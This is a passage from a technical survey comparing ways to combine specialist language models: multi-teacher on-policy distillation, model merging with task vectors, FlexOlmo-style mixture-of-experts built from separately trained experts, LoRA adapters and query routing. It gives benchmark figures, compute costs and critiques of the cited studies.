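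NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes two rounds of distillation. The first distills general and agentic teachers into one student. NVIDIA then trains more teachers from that student and distills again, using the old and new teachers together. In areas without a specialist, the teacher is a copy of the student from before distillation, which should limit drift. Xiaomi's creative-writing result shows that such a teacher doesn't always prevent a decline.

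Other developers use fewer teachers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines two specialists, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) combines specialists in software engineering, tool use, terminal commands, web programming and general knowledge.

### Long answers crowd out short ones

Giving a domain a fixed share of the prompts does not guarantee it the same share of the training. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) distilled mathematics, code and instruction-following teachers into SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. They had expected the teachers might contradict one another, but strong disagreement affected only 0.62% of tokens, and leaving the most disputed tokens out of training made the student slightly worse.

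The cause lay in the length of the answers. Gao and colleagues averaged the loss over all tokens in a batch, so a domain's share of training was

share = (its prompts × its average length) / (the same product, summed over all domains)

Mathematics and code answers averaged about 10,500 tokens, while instruction-following answers averaged 409. Instruction following therefore supplied 20.3% of the prompts but 0.99% of the tokens that the student trained on. Gao and colleagues would have needed about 34 times as many instruction-following prompts to give it an equal share of the tokens. The student's instruction-following score rose from 41.5 to 43.6, while the instruction-following teacher scored 51.1.

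They made three corrections instead. First, they weighted the loss in each domain so that all three had equal shares. The weight for instruction following was about 33. Second, they shifted weight towards the domains where the student was still furthest from its teacher. The opposite rule caused training to break down at step 74. Third, they recalculated the student's probabilities before each of the four updates on a batch of answers, so that the scores stayed current.

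| Method | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed fine-tuning (starting model) | 25.67 | 0% |
| Plain averaging | 27.87 | 32.9% |
| Standard distillation | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 28.96 | 49.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 30.46 | 71.7% |
| Distillation with all three corrections | 31.24 | 83.4% |

The corrections account for only part of the rise in recovery from 35.6% to 83.4%, because Gao and colleagues also changed the batch size and the number of updates. Standard distillation with those new settings scored 29.28, a recovery of 54%. The remaining rise, from 54% to 83.4%, came from the corrections. Even at 54%, standard distillation scored well below task arithmetic, which combined the same three teachers without further training.

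This result is much worse than Xiaomi's, perhaps partly because the two teams average the loss differently. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 10,500 tokens and one of 409. Averaging over all tokens gives the long answer 96% of the influence. Ma and colleagues' published formula first divides each answer's loss by its length, so each answer gets half. Their recovery was about as high in instruction following as in software engineering. Beam's developers average over all the tokens in a batch, as Gao and colleagues did at first, so Beam could have the same problem if one specialist's tasks produce much longer answers.

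The corrections don't always help. *MOPD-Router* (2026) reports a test on two small Qwen3 students in which the method of Gao and colleagues scored 0.7 points above standard distillation with the larger student and 2.3 points below it with the smaller one. The paper also questions assigning each prompt a single teacher, since a math problem may also require code or a particular format. Its alternative weighs all the teachers at every token, favoring those whose predictions reflect what they learned in their own specialist training. On prompts with domain labels, this scored 3.95 points above standard distillation. With three teachers, however, four models have to process every answer instead of one, because the method uses all the teachers and the base model they came from.

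## Merging and distillation compared by GPU-hours: Apple and Duke's study

On-policy distillation takes a lot of computing, but most published comparisons count training steps or answers rather than processor time. In October 2026, Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University counted GPU-hours and tuned every method separately. They found that the methods were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in the GPU-hours they used.

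The researchers worked with four models, Qwen3-1.7B, Ministral-3-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B, whose names give their size in billions of weights. They used reinforcement learning to train two sets of three specialists from each model. The mixed set combines mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The agent set combines database queries, household tasks in a text-based simulation and shopping on a simulated website, all of which take several steps. Eleven tests cover these areas plus science and general knowledge, which no specialist trained on.

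### Four kinds of distillation

Xie and colleagues first had each specialist answer prompts from its domain and kept only the correct answers. Off-policy fine-tuning trains the student on those answers, and a second off-policy method also trains it on the specialist's probabilities for every possible token. In a hybrid method, the student writes its own reply at each turn, but everything before that turn comes from the specialist's recording, so the student never acts in a live environment. In on-policy distillation, the method Xiaomi uses, the student carries out the whole task itself.

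The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. "Elsewhere" is the average change from the base model, in points, on tests outside the specialists' domains. Xie and colleagues report GPU-hours only for distillation.

| Method | Mixed set: recovery | GPU-hours | Elsewhere | Agent set: recovery | GPU-hours | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy fine-tuning | 98.2% | 26 | −3.0 | 99.0% | 18 | −2.0 |
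| Off-policy with full probabilities | 97.3% | 52 | −1.6 | 97.6% | 26 | −3.3 |
| Hybrid | 96.9% | 161 | −0.6 | 97.8% | 356 | +0.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 97.9% | 383 | −0.8 | 99.3% | 416 | +0.6 |
| Best merge | 98.9% | – | −1.1 | 99.0% | – | +0.7 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 102.3% | – | −0.4 | 100.3% | – | +2.1 |

The four kinds of distillation scored too close together to rank, since repeated runs of the same method often differed by about two points. On-policy distillation used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as off-policy fine-tuning on the mixed set and 23.1 times as many on the agent set. Generating the student's outputs, including its actions in the simulations, took about 90% of that time. Scoring by the specialists took less than 3%, consistent with Xiaomi's claim that the teachers add little delay.

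On-policy distillation did have the advantage of harming other abilities less. Averaged over all four models and both sets, scores outside the specialists' domains fell by 2.5 points with on-policy distillation and 3.6 with off-policy fine-tuning.

### What the hours leave out

The GPU-hours cover a single training run and exclude training the specialists, generating their answers beforehand, testing, and searching for a learning rate.

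Leaving out the answers favors off-policy fine-tuning, which can't do without them. With the GPU-hours for the answers (13.6 and 45.3) added to those for fine-tuning, the ratios shrink considerably:

mixed set: 383.3 / (25.9 + 13.6) = 9.7

agent set: 415.8 / (18.0 + 45.3) = 6.6

The ratios grow further when a developer tries several learning rates, because the same collected answers can be reused in every run. With five rates, on-policy distillation takes about 13 times as many GPU-hours on the mixed set and 15 times as many on the agent set.

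### Why the cheaper method kept up

Xie and colleagues answer the worry about exposure bias, that a student goes astray after its own mistakes, with a bound. Let L be the KL divergence between teacher and student, teacher first, added up over all the tokens of a whole answer or session. Then

|teacher's success rate − student's success rate| ≤ √(L / 2)

If L is 0.02, the two success rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The bound covers the student's own mistakes, even though computing L requires only text that the teacher wrote. But L is summed over tokens, and once it reaches 2, the bound allows any difference. A 10,000-token answer reaches that total at an average divergence of 0.0002 per token. The bound shows that off-policy training can work, but experiments are needed to determine whether it works for long answers.

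Off-policy fine-tuning also needs more care. For Qwen3-8B, changing the learning rate alone moved its validation score by up to 11.3 points. Keeping the specialists' wrong answers in the training data lowered its recovery by 6.5 points on the mixed set and 7.0 on the agent set, while the hybrid and on-policy methods lost at most 1.6 points. A researcher who uses unfiltered answers and the same learning rate for every method will therefore tend to find that on-policy training performs better.

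Xie and colleagues suspected that this had happened in earlier work, so they reran four published comparisons. One was Open-MOPD, Gao and colleagues' study with three specialists. In the other three, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD, one larger teacher trains a smaller student. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead in points.

| Study | Tasks | Published lead | Lead after tuning both methods and filtering answers |
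|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | Mathematics, code, instruction following | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | Grade-school mathematics | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | Household tasks | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | Mathematics with a programming tool | 6.0 | 0.1 |

On-policy distillation stayed ahead in all four, but by a much smaller margin. The biggest change, in TCOD, came mostly from the format of the training data. The software's default setting trains the student only on the last message of each session. When Xie and colleagues trained the student on every action, off-policy fine-tuning scored 65.7 instead of the published 28.8, before any tuning.

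The Open-MOPD row is less damaging than it looks, because the published score that Xie and colleagues used to represent fine-tuning, 25.7, belongs to the model from which Gao and colleagues started their distillation. Gao and colleagues had a separate baseline trained on filtered answers, which the rerun doesn't use as the reference. For three of the four studies, Xie and colleagues also tuned on the same tests they report, which could inflate both methods' scores.

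### When the teachers are larger

The methods were interchangeable when the specialists were the same size as the student, but not when Xie and colleagues trained the 1.7B student with the 8B specialists as teachers.

| Method | Mixed set: recovery | Elsewhere | Agent set: recovery | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy fine-tuning | 92.5% | −9.2 | 99.3% | −14.8 |
| Off-policy with full probabilities | 88.6% | −8.4 | 93.0% | −11.7 |
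| Hybrid | 80.9% | −3.0 | 78.9% | −1.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 77.4% | −2.3 | 73.3% | −3.3 |

With off-policy fine-tuning, the small student learned almost everything the large specialists had gained on the agent tasks, but its scores on everything else fell by nearly 15 points. With on-policy distillation, it learned less but lost far less elsewhere. It may have both learned and forgotten less because it changed less, so a fair test would compare the losses when both methods recover the same share of the specialists' gains. Still, a 15-point loss outside the trained domains would usually be unacceptable for a general-purpose assistant, which gives its developer a good reason to use the compute that on-policy training requires.

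Xie and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion weights. The companies that chose on-policy distillation train models many times that size, so the study doesn't show that Xiaomi or DeepSeek chose badly.

### How the merges did

Merging recovered as much as distillation on Qwen3-8B, averaging 99.0% over the two sets. It took minutes of calculation, plus GPU time to test the candidates. On Qwen3-1.7B the average was 87.3%. Xie and colleagues conclude that merging works better in larger models, but recovery didn't rise consistently with size across the four models. On the agent set, Qwen3.5-4B recovered 86.8% and Ministral-3-3B 77.6%, both less than the 88.3% of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

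Recovery also depended on which specialists were merged. Over the four models, merges recovered 96.6% on the mixed set and 87.9% on the agent set, where the skills overlap. The three agents all take turns with an environment, so they probably rely on many of the same weights but require different changes to them. When Xie and colleagues added 0.7 times each task vector to Qwen3.5-4B, the merge recovered about 80% of the gains in household tasks and shopping, but minus 117% on database queries. The best merge they found recovered 73.5% on database queries.

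A hard merge also takes longer to tune. On the agent set, six candidates were enough for Qwen3-8B, whereas Ministral-3-3B still lagged after 64.

### Joint training

Joint reinforcement learning trains one model on all domains at once, with no specialists to combine. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and set, it recovered 98.6%, more than any form of distillation (about 97%) or merging (92%). It also lowered scores elsewhere the least, by 1.1 points. The methods differed most in this respect for Qwen3.5-4B on the agent set. The base model scored 68.1 on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems and the jointly trained model 67.4, but the merge scored 46.5, off-policy fine-tuning 48.7 and on-policy distillation 53.3.

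Ma and colleagues had found the reverse at Xiaomi, where on-policy distillation did better than joint training, though by a margin that chance could explain. Neither result supports training specialists to improve accuracy. The better reason to train them is that separate teams can work in parallel.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) makes the two routes easier to compare. It fine-tunes Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then applies reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks, either separately, to produce five specialists, or on the combined data. It then merges the specialists by task arithmetic or distills them, off-policy or on-policy, with the same prompts as the joint run. With equal data, the five specialist runs together cover as many prompts as the joint run. Distillation adds to that total by going through the prompts again, while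 merging adds almost nothing.

### Why these merges kept their skills

The merges of Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of their agent skills, whereas most FusionEval merges lost nearly all of their tool use. On the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-4B completed 1.6% before training, the specialist 79.6% and the merge 71.4%. These results contradict one possible explanation for the difference, that merging preserves only abilities the base model already had.

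Another possible explanation is the training method. Xie and colleagues trained their specialists by reinforcement learning, while Cai and colleagues fine-tuned FusionEval's on prepared examples. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly by training specialists from Llama-3.1-8B in both ways and merging them in pairs. The table shows the average share of its score that a specialist lost when merged by TIES.

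| Training | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Logic puzzles | Ranking documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8.3% | 4.1% | 25% | 58% | 2.7% | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 24% | 4.7% | 7.1% |

Specialists from reinforcement learning also lost less with the other three merging formulas, and with smaller and larger base models.

Ren and colleagues attribute this to smaller weight changes. The mathematics specialist's task vector had a length of 6.50 after fine-tuning and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Part of the difference comes from the training text. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written itself gave a length of 2.36, since such text asks for less change. The rest, they argue, comes from how reinforcement learning scales its updates. Their default algorithm has the model answer each prompt several times,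 subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the spread. If answers are simply right or wrong and a share p of them is right, the average size of this factor is

2 · √(p · (1 − p))

which is 1 when half the answers are right, 0.6 at 90% and 0.2 at 99%. Training slows down as the model masters a task, while fine-tuning keeps pushing with the same strength.

The comparison has two problems. Ren and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for fine-tuning, which by itself would lengthen the task vectors. They also started the reinforcement-learning specialists from a different model, one already fine-tuned on mathematics, code and instruction following together. The specialists lost 2% or less on those three tasks. On the two tasks not included in that earlier fine-tuning, the advantage is less consistent. The puzzle specialist lost 24%, and the ranking specialist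 lost more than its fine-tuned counterpart. So the training method probably helps, but some of the benefit must come from starting with a shared model that already has the skills, as in Google's study.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *No Pain, More Gain*, trained five specialists from the same Qwen3-4B model and averaged them. The merged model kept 62% of the finance specialist's gain, which came from reinforcement learning. The law, medicine and tool-use specialists were fine-tuned instead, and the merged model kept 41% of the gain in law and 20% in medicine. It did worst on tool use, completing 0.9% of the tasks (one out of 114), compared with 66.7% for the specialist and 5.3% for the starting model. This repeats the FusionEval failure with a fine-tuned tool-use specialist, although tool use may be harder to merge however it is trained.

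Small coefficients could explain why tool use suffers most. FusionEval's task arithmetic added 0.3 times each task vector, while the merges that Xie and colleagues selected for Qwen3-8B used coefficients of 0.5 to 1.3. Some skills appear only when most of a specialist's change is present. In the agent set for Qwen3.5-4B, averaging, which adds a third of each change, recovered 17% of the gain in shopping, while a coefficient of 0.7 recovered 81%. *Branch and Consolidate* reports the same pattern in larger models. When Kuaishou's researchers moved a model step by step towards each specialist, business knowledge improved early, but agent tasks and general reasoning gained little, or got worse, until the model was close to the specialist.

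If this is right, reinforcement learning helps because it makes small changes to the weights, which allows a merge to use large coefficients and keep nearly all of each specialist's change without moving far from the base model. With the long task vectors from fine-tuning, the same coefficients would do too much damage. Retraining FusionEval's tool-use specialist by reinforcement learning and repeating the merge would test this explanation.

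### Merging first, distilling afterwards

A poor merge can still be a good starting point for distillation. Kim and colleagues, at KAIST and Kakao, start with the average of the specialists and train it by on-policy distillation for 100 updates. Every 25 updates, they test the model on validation questions from each domain. If it has recovered 60% or less of a specialist's gain in a domain, they add another 0.3 times that specialist's task vector and continue training.

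The five-domain average of recovery was as follows.

| Start of on-policy distillation | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Average of the specialists | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Brief fine-tuning on all domains | 59.0% | 46.5% |
| Average, with further merging during training | 86.9% | 76.0% |

For the smaller model, the threshold was 40%. Most of the gain for Qwen3-4B came from tool use, where the success rate rose from 11.4% with a single merge at the start to 69.3%, slightly above the specialist's. The program added the tool-use vector at all three checks, bringing its total coefficient to 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. This fits the idea that tool use needs its specialist's whole change. Timing also mattered, as adding the same total coefficients at the beginning gave 79.0%, while adding them after distillation gave 23.3%.

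Kim and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid the brief fine-tuning stage, but the higher recovery matters much more than the small amount of compute saved. The stage used 167 million tokens for Qwen3-4B. By the rule of thumb from earlier sections, that takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly nine hours on one A100 processor at 40% of its top speed.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *P2-MOPD*, let the training itself choose the coefficients. Each weight matrix in the student is

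W = B + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ

where B is trainable, the task vectors τ stay fixed, and each α is a trainable number. To decide how to change an α, the program multiplies the task vector by the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), weight by weight, and adds up the products. With a gradient of (−0.2, 0.1) and a task vector of (0.5, 0.1), the sum is −0.10 + 0.01 = −0.09. It is negative, so a larger α would lower the loss.

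They used four of the five domains, leaving out tool use. The starting merge recovered 43% with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Qwen3-1.7B. Ordinary on-policy distillation from that merge reached 83.1% and 80.9% after 100 steps, and the new method reached 94.9% and 94.7%. With the smaller model, nearly all of the new method's advantage was in medicine, where the specialist was a fine-tuned model. With the larger one, medicine and instruction following each accounted for about half. Ordinary distillation hardly moved the student along the medical task vector, whereas the new method raised its trainable coefficient for medicine from 0.25 to about 0.64. Training the coefficients alone, with B fixed, reached only 53.0% and 49.3%.

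Each step took 24% longer with Qwen3-4B and 9% longer with Qwen3-1.7B. But the method needed at most 31% of ordinary distillation's running time to pass its final recovery with the larger model, and 55% with the smaller one. A cut to 31% would reduce the 383 GPU-hours that Xie and colleagues measured for on-policy distillation on the mixed set to about 119. That is still three times as many as off-policy fine-tuning took, including the GPU-hours for its recorded answers.

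Wang et al. and Kim et al. tested off-policy fine-tuning only as preparation for on-policy training, not as a complete alternative. Their baselines are also unstable. On-policy distillation from the plain 1.7B starting model scored 49.0 on medical questions in one paper and 5.2 in the other.

### Specialists that have moved far from the base

*Branch and Consolidate* includes off-policy fine-tuning, and merging fails in that setting. Its six specialists come from a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. Each had large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which together moved it much further from the base model than reinforcement learning alone usually does.

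| Method | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Off-policy fine-tuning on correct answers | 10.7% |
| Plain averaging | 24.1% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| TIES | 42.3% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 79.8% |
| Kuaishou's main stage, started from the base model | 71.4% |
| Kuaishou's main stage, started from a merge | 91.3% |
| The same, with refinement | 97.0% |

Starting from a merged model raised recovery by 20 points and took a few minutes of calculation. The Kuaishou team attributes the gain to closer agreement between student and specialist on likely next tokens. Before merging, they shared between 69% and 86% of their 32 most likely tokens, depending on the domain, and merging raised the overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Other parts of the recipe mattered more. Averaging the loss over all tokens, which lets long answers dominate, lowered recovery by 30.6 points. Removing a frozen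 copy of the merged model that served as an extra teacher lowered it by almost the same amount.

The student still lagged in general reasoning, so the refinement stage began with another merge, which averaged the student with the general-reasoning specialist. The team then trained the merged model for ten more updates. This stage took 35 GPU-hours and raised the score from 96.9% to 99.6% of the specialist's, compared with 97.0% for ten updates without the merge. Doubling the 550-hour main stage had helped less than refinement, so the second merge saved roughly 500 GPU-hours.

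These percentages magnify small differences. The specialists scored only 3.6 points above the base model on average, so 20 percentage points of recovery amount to 0.7 points on the tests. The 10.7% for off-policy fine-tuning is also doubtful because the Kuaishou team gave every baseline the learning rate it used for its own on-policy method, while Xie and colleagues found that off-policy methods often needed a rate about five times as high.

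## Keeping specialists separate: FlexOlmo

Merging and distillation both produce one set of weights for every domain. A developer can instead keep parts of the specialists separate and choose among them while the model runs. This avoids most of the interference between their weight changes, but the model grows with every specialist added.

The usual way to do this relies on the structure of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each made up mainly of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and the feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are feed-forward layers, and each block has its own experts and router.

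In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) at Meta built such a model from separately trained specialists. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. Each block of the combined model uses the feed-forward layers of the three specialists and the original Llama-2 as its experts. They averaged all the other weights and added a router that picks two experts per token.

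The router started with random weights, so the combined model needed another 80 billion tokens of training on data from all the domains. This stage took 23% of the project's 926 GPU-days, or about 5,100 GPU-hours. The finished model averaged 47.9 over five groups of tests, compared with 40.7 for Llama-2 and 44.5 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. In a shorter run, freezing the experts during this stage made no difference to the average score, so the training mostly improved the router and the averaged layers.

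### Training experts without sharing data

The last stage of Branch-Train-MiX requires all the data in one place, but a hospital or publisher may be unable to hand over its data for legal or commercial reasons. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this requirement, developed at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

1. Ai2 trains a public model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text and gives it to every data owner.
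2. Each owner turns it into a model with two experts, both copied from the public feed-forward layers. The owner trains one of them on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen.
3. The owner hands over the trained expert and a small piece of the router, but not the data.
4. Ai2 places all the experts next to the public one.

Each owner trains a new expert alongside the same frozen public expert, so the new experts learn to work with it and, indirectly, with one another. When Shi and colleagues left out this coordination, the average score in a test with four experts fell to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

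The experiment simulated the data owners. Ai2 assembled the seven "closed" collections itself, from sources such as news articles, Reddit posts and scanned textbooks, and trained all the experts.

### Building the router from separate pieces

The router has one row of numbers per expert. To score an expert for a token, it multiplies each number in that expert's row by the matching number in the signal arriving at the layer, then adds up the products. Suppose the signal is (2, 1) and the rows are (1, 1) for the public expert, (2, 0) for mathematics and (0, 1) for news. The scores are 3, 4 and 1. If the router uses two experts per token, it picks mathematics and the public expert and weights their outputs by about 0.7 and 0.3.

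Each row depends on only one expert, so each owner can prepare its own row. An existing program turns 1,000 of the owner's documents into lists of numbers representing their content, and the average of these lists is the row's starting value. The owner then trains the row together with the expert.

During this training, the mathematics expert is scored only against the public expert, never against the news expert. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a small amount from the score of every owner's expert, so that it has to outscore the public one by a clear margin. Removing this correction lowered the average from 46.7 to 45.8.

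As an optional further step, owners can pick out public documents that resemble their private ones, and Ai2 trains only the router on them. This training used 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what a single expert trained on, and raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8.

### FlexOlmo against merging and joint training

The table shows the test with four experts: public text, mathematics, code and educational text. The average covers eight groups of tests.

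| Model | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics specialist | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code specialist | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Plain averaging | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 |
| Ensemble of all specialists | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

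FlexOlmo recovered the mathematics specialist's entire gain over the public model, while plain averaging recovered 22%. It recovered 76% of the code specialist's gain, less than the ensemble did. The comparison with merging is incomplete because Shi and colleagues tried only plain and weighted averaging, not task arithmetic, which usually beat averaging in the studies above.

Joint training is the harder comparison. With the same compute as FlexOlmo, a jointly trained mixture-of-experts model was trained on only half the data and scored slightly lower. With all the data and twice the compute, it scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo.

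With all seven closed collections, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 on a wider set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 41%, but the averages in its tables rise by only 24% with eight experts and 30% with four.

### Removing an expert

If a data owner later withdraws, for example when a license expires, Ai2 can delete that owner's expert and its row in the router, and no weights trained on the owner's data remain. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert this way, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. A teacher's influence can't be deleted this way from a distilled student, because it is spread through all of the student's weights.

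While the expert is part of the model, some of its training data can leak. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and had it continue each one ten times. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 1.6% for the separate mathematics specialist and 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen them. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

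### Size and computation

One expert consists of 4.33 billion weights, and the shared layers have about 3 billion. With n experts, the totals are

stored weights ≈ 3.0 + 4.33 · n billion

weights used per token ≈ 3.0 + 4.33 · (number of active experts) billion

With eight experts, four of them active, the model stores about 37.6 billion weights and uses about 20.3 billion per token. At two bytes per weight, it needs 75 GB of memory. A merge of the specialists would need 15 GB, however many there were, and about a third of the computation per token.

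Using more experts per token does not necessarily help. Shi and colleagues found that scores on a broad knowledge test leveled off at four active experts. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested the released seven-expert version, and its score on the same test fell from 55.2 with four experts active to 51.0 with all seven. Irrelevant experts apparently add noise when the router has to include them.

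### Adding skills to a finished chat model

FlexOlmo's experts learned from plain text. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that the frozen layers limited what the experts could learn. A tool-use expert has to learn new tokens that mark a function call, but the weights for individual tokens lie outside the feed-forward layers. With those weights frozen, the expert scored 20.3 on tool use, about the same as without any tool training, and unfreezing them raised the score to 46.4. Reinforcement learning required unfreezing everything.

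The experts' shared layers then no longer match, so Morrison and colleagues average them, as in Branch-Train-MiX. They then train the router on 5% of the fine-tuning data. After averaging, removing an expert leaves some of its training in the shared layers until someone recalculates the average without it.

Their method, BAR, combined a general chat model with experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

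| Method | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Chat | Average of seven areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 48.9 | 31.3 |
| Averaging, full training of specialists | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Averaging, lighter training of specialists | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 42.6 | 36.9 |
| BAR | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| Retraining, fine-tuning stages only | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 43.9 | 47.8 |
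| Retraining, all stages | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 50.5 |

The full training includes a long stage of continued pre-training, which moves specialists so far apart that averaging them destroys the model. BAR can use the same training because it keeps the experts separate.

BAR also reduces the compute needed for updates. When Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with a better one, the code score rose by 16.5 points and no other area lost more than 0.5. As in the MEMO example, retraining on everything takes more compute with each domain added, while each BAR update requires training only one expert, plus a little router training.

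The paper's claim that existing domains do not suffer is too strong, since the chat score fell by ten points. BAR also needs most of its experts for every token. It scored 55.1 in mathematics with four of its five experts active, but 19.5 with three. With four active, it uses about 20 billion of its 25 billion weights per token, by the formulas above.

Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, eliminate router training. They run sample texts with known domains through the specialists and solve for the router that best predicts each token's domain. This is a least-squares problem like the one in RegMean. The formula needs only two running sums over the tokens, so they can add or remove a domain by adding or subtracting its contribution to those sums. They report that 20 labeled examples worked almost as well as 820.

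They applied this to four Llama specialists from MergeBench, each with three billion weights. The combined model retained 96.8% of the specialists' scores on average, compared with 76.3% for plain averaging, and used only one expert per token. The specialists had not had the coordinated training that was essential for FlexOlmo. They probably differed less from their base model than Ai2's specialists did after 50 billion tokens of continued pre-training.

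All these methods require someone to sort the data into domains beforehand. Ai2's *EMO* (2026) presents a model whose experts specialize during pre-training without this sorting. On a given task, the model nearly matches its full performance using 12.5% of its experts. But EMO trains all its experts together, so it doesn't help owners who can't share their data.

### LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is a much smaller module than an expert. The small matrices that LoRA trains come in pairs, B and A, and the product of each pair is the change to one weight matrix W:

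output = W · x + B · (A · x)

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The number r, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. The adapter needs r · (d + k) weights instead of d · k. FlexOlmo's public model has 32 blocks, each with three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. At rank 16, the sizes are

one full matrix: 4,096 × 11,008 ≈ 45.1 million weights

its adapter: 16 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 241,664 weights

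adapters for all 96 matrices: about 23.2 million weights, or 46 MB

The model takes up 14.6 GB, so a thousand such adapters take up about as much memory as three copies of it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, counted 7,051 public adapters for seven base models and found a median rank of 16.

An operator can add an adapter's change to W permanently. The model then runs at normal speed, but each adapter needs its own full copy of the weights. Alternatively, the operator can keep one shared copy of W and compute B · (A · x) separately for each request. The server can then answer requests for different adapters at the same time and load or drop adapters as needed. *S-LoRA* (2023) introduced a system that serves thousands of adapters from one machine. A page from the vLLM project (2026), which makes a widely used serving program, gives the example of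 five customers who each use a tenth of a graphics processor and could share one.

Using more adapters at once slows the server down, however. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, measured vLLM handling 256 simultaneous requests on Llama-3.2-3B. Generating one token for every request took 21.9 milliseconds with 8 different adapters and 48.8 milliseconds with 128, which cut the output from about 11,700 tokens per second to 5,200. Much of the slowdown is waste, because vLLM reserves enough work units for all 256 requests for each adapter, even if only two requests use it.

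Li and colleagues' system reserves fewer units and drops the adapter partway through an answer, so the base model finishes it. It handled up to three times as many requests but lost an average of 1.8 points in accuracy. Such figures are hard to compare across systems. Kliukovkin found that 27 papers used the name "vLLM" for at least five different baselines. Real traffic may also be less varied than 128 adapters in one batch, since 1% of the public adapters accounted for 30% of downloads.

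The main question is how much skill an adapter can hold. Pirchert and colleagues compressed six of FlexOlmo's experts into adapters, partly because the full-size version was too large for the machines available to their partners in a Danish language project, as Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) explains. Their best version had 10.75 billion weights and averaged 47.2, compared with 33.27 billion and 45.5 for the full-size version.

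The tests don't include programming, news writing or poetry, which several of the experts were built for, so the apparent saving without loss may not hold for those skills. The best version reduced the news expert to rank 1, which leaves almost nothing of it. The team had also chosen the ranks using one of the six groups of tests in the average. The mathematics expert kept rank 2,048, at which an adapter is about two thirds the size of the full expert, and compressing it to that rank still made it slightly less accurate. So adapters save a lot of space for small changes, but a skill that takes long training may need a much larger adapter.

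### Sending each query to one model

The simplest way to keep specialists separate is to leave them whole and have a router send each query to one of them. This requires no changes to their weights, and the specialists can have different designs. The table compares the size of this arrangement with the sizes of the others, for a public model and seven specialists of FlexOlmo's size.

| Arrangement | Stored weights | Memory | Weights used per token |
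|---|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 7.3 billion | 15 GB | 7.3 billion |
| Public model with seven rank-16 adapters | 7.5 billion | 15 GB | 7.3 billion |
| FlexOlmo, four experts active | 37.6 billion | 75 GB | 20.3 billion |
| Eight whole models | 58.4 billion | 117 GB | 7.3 billion |

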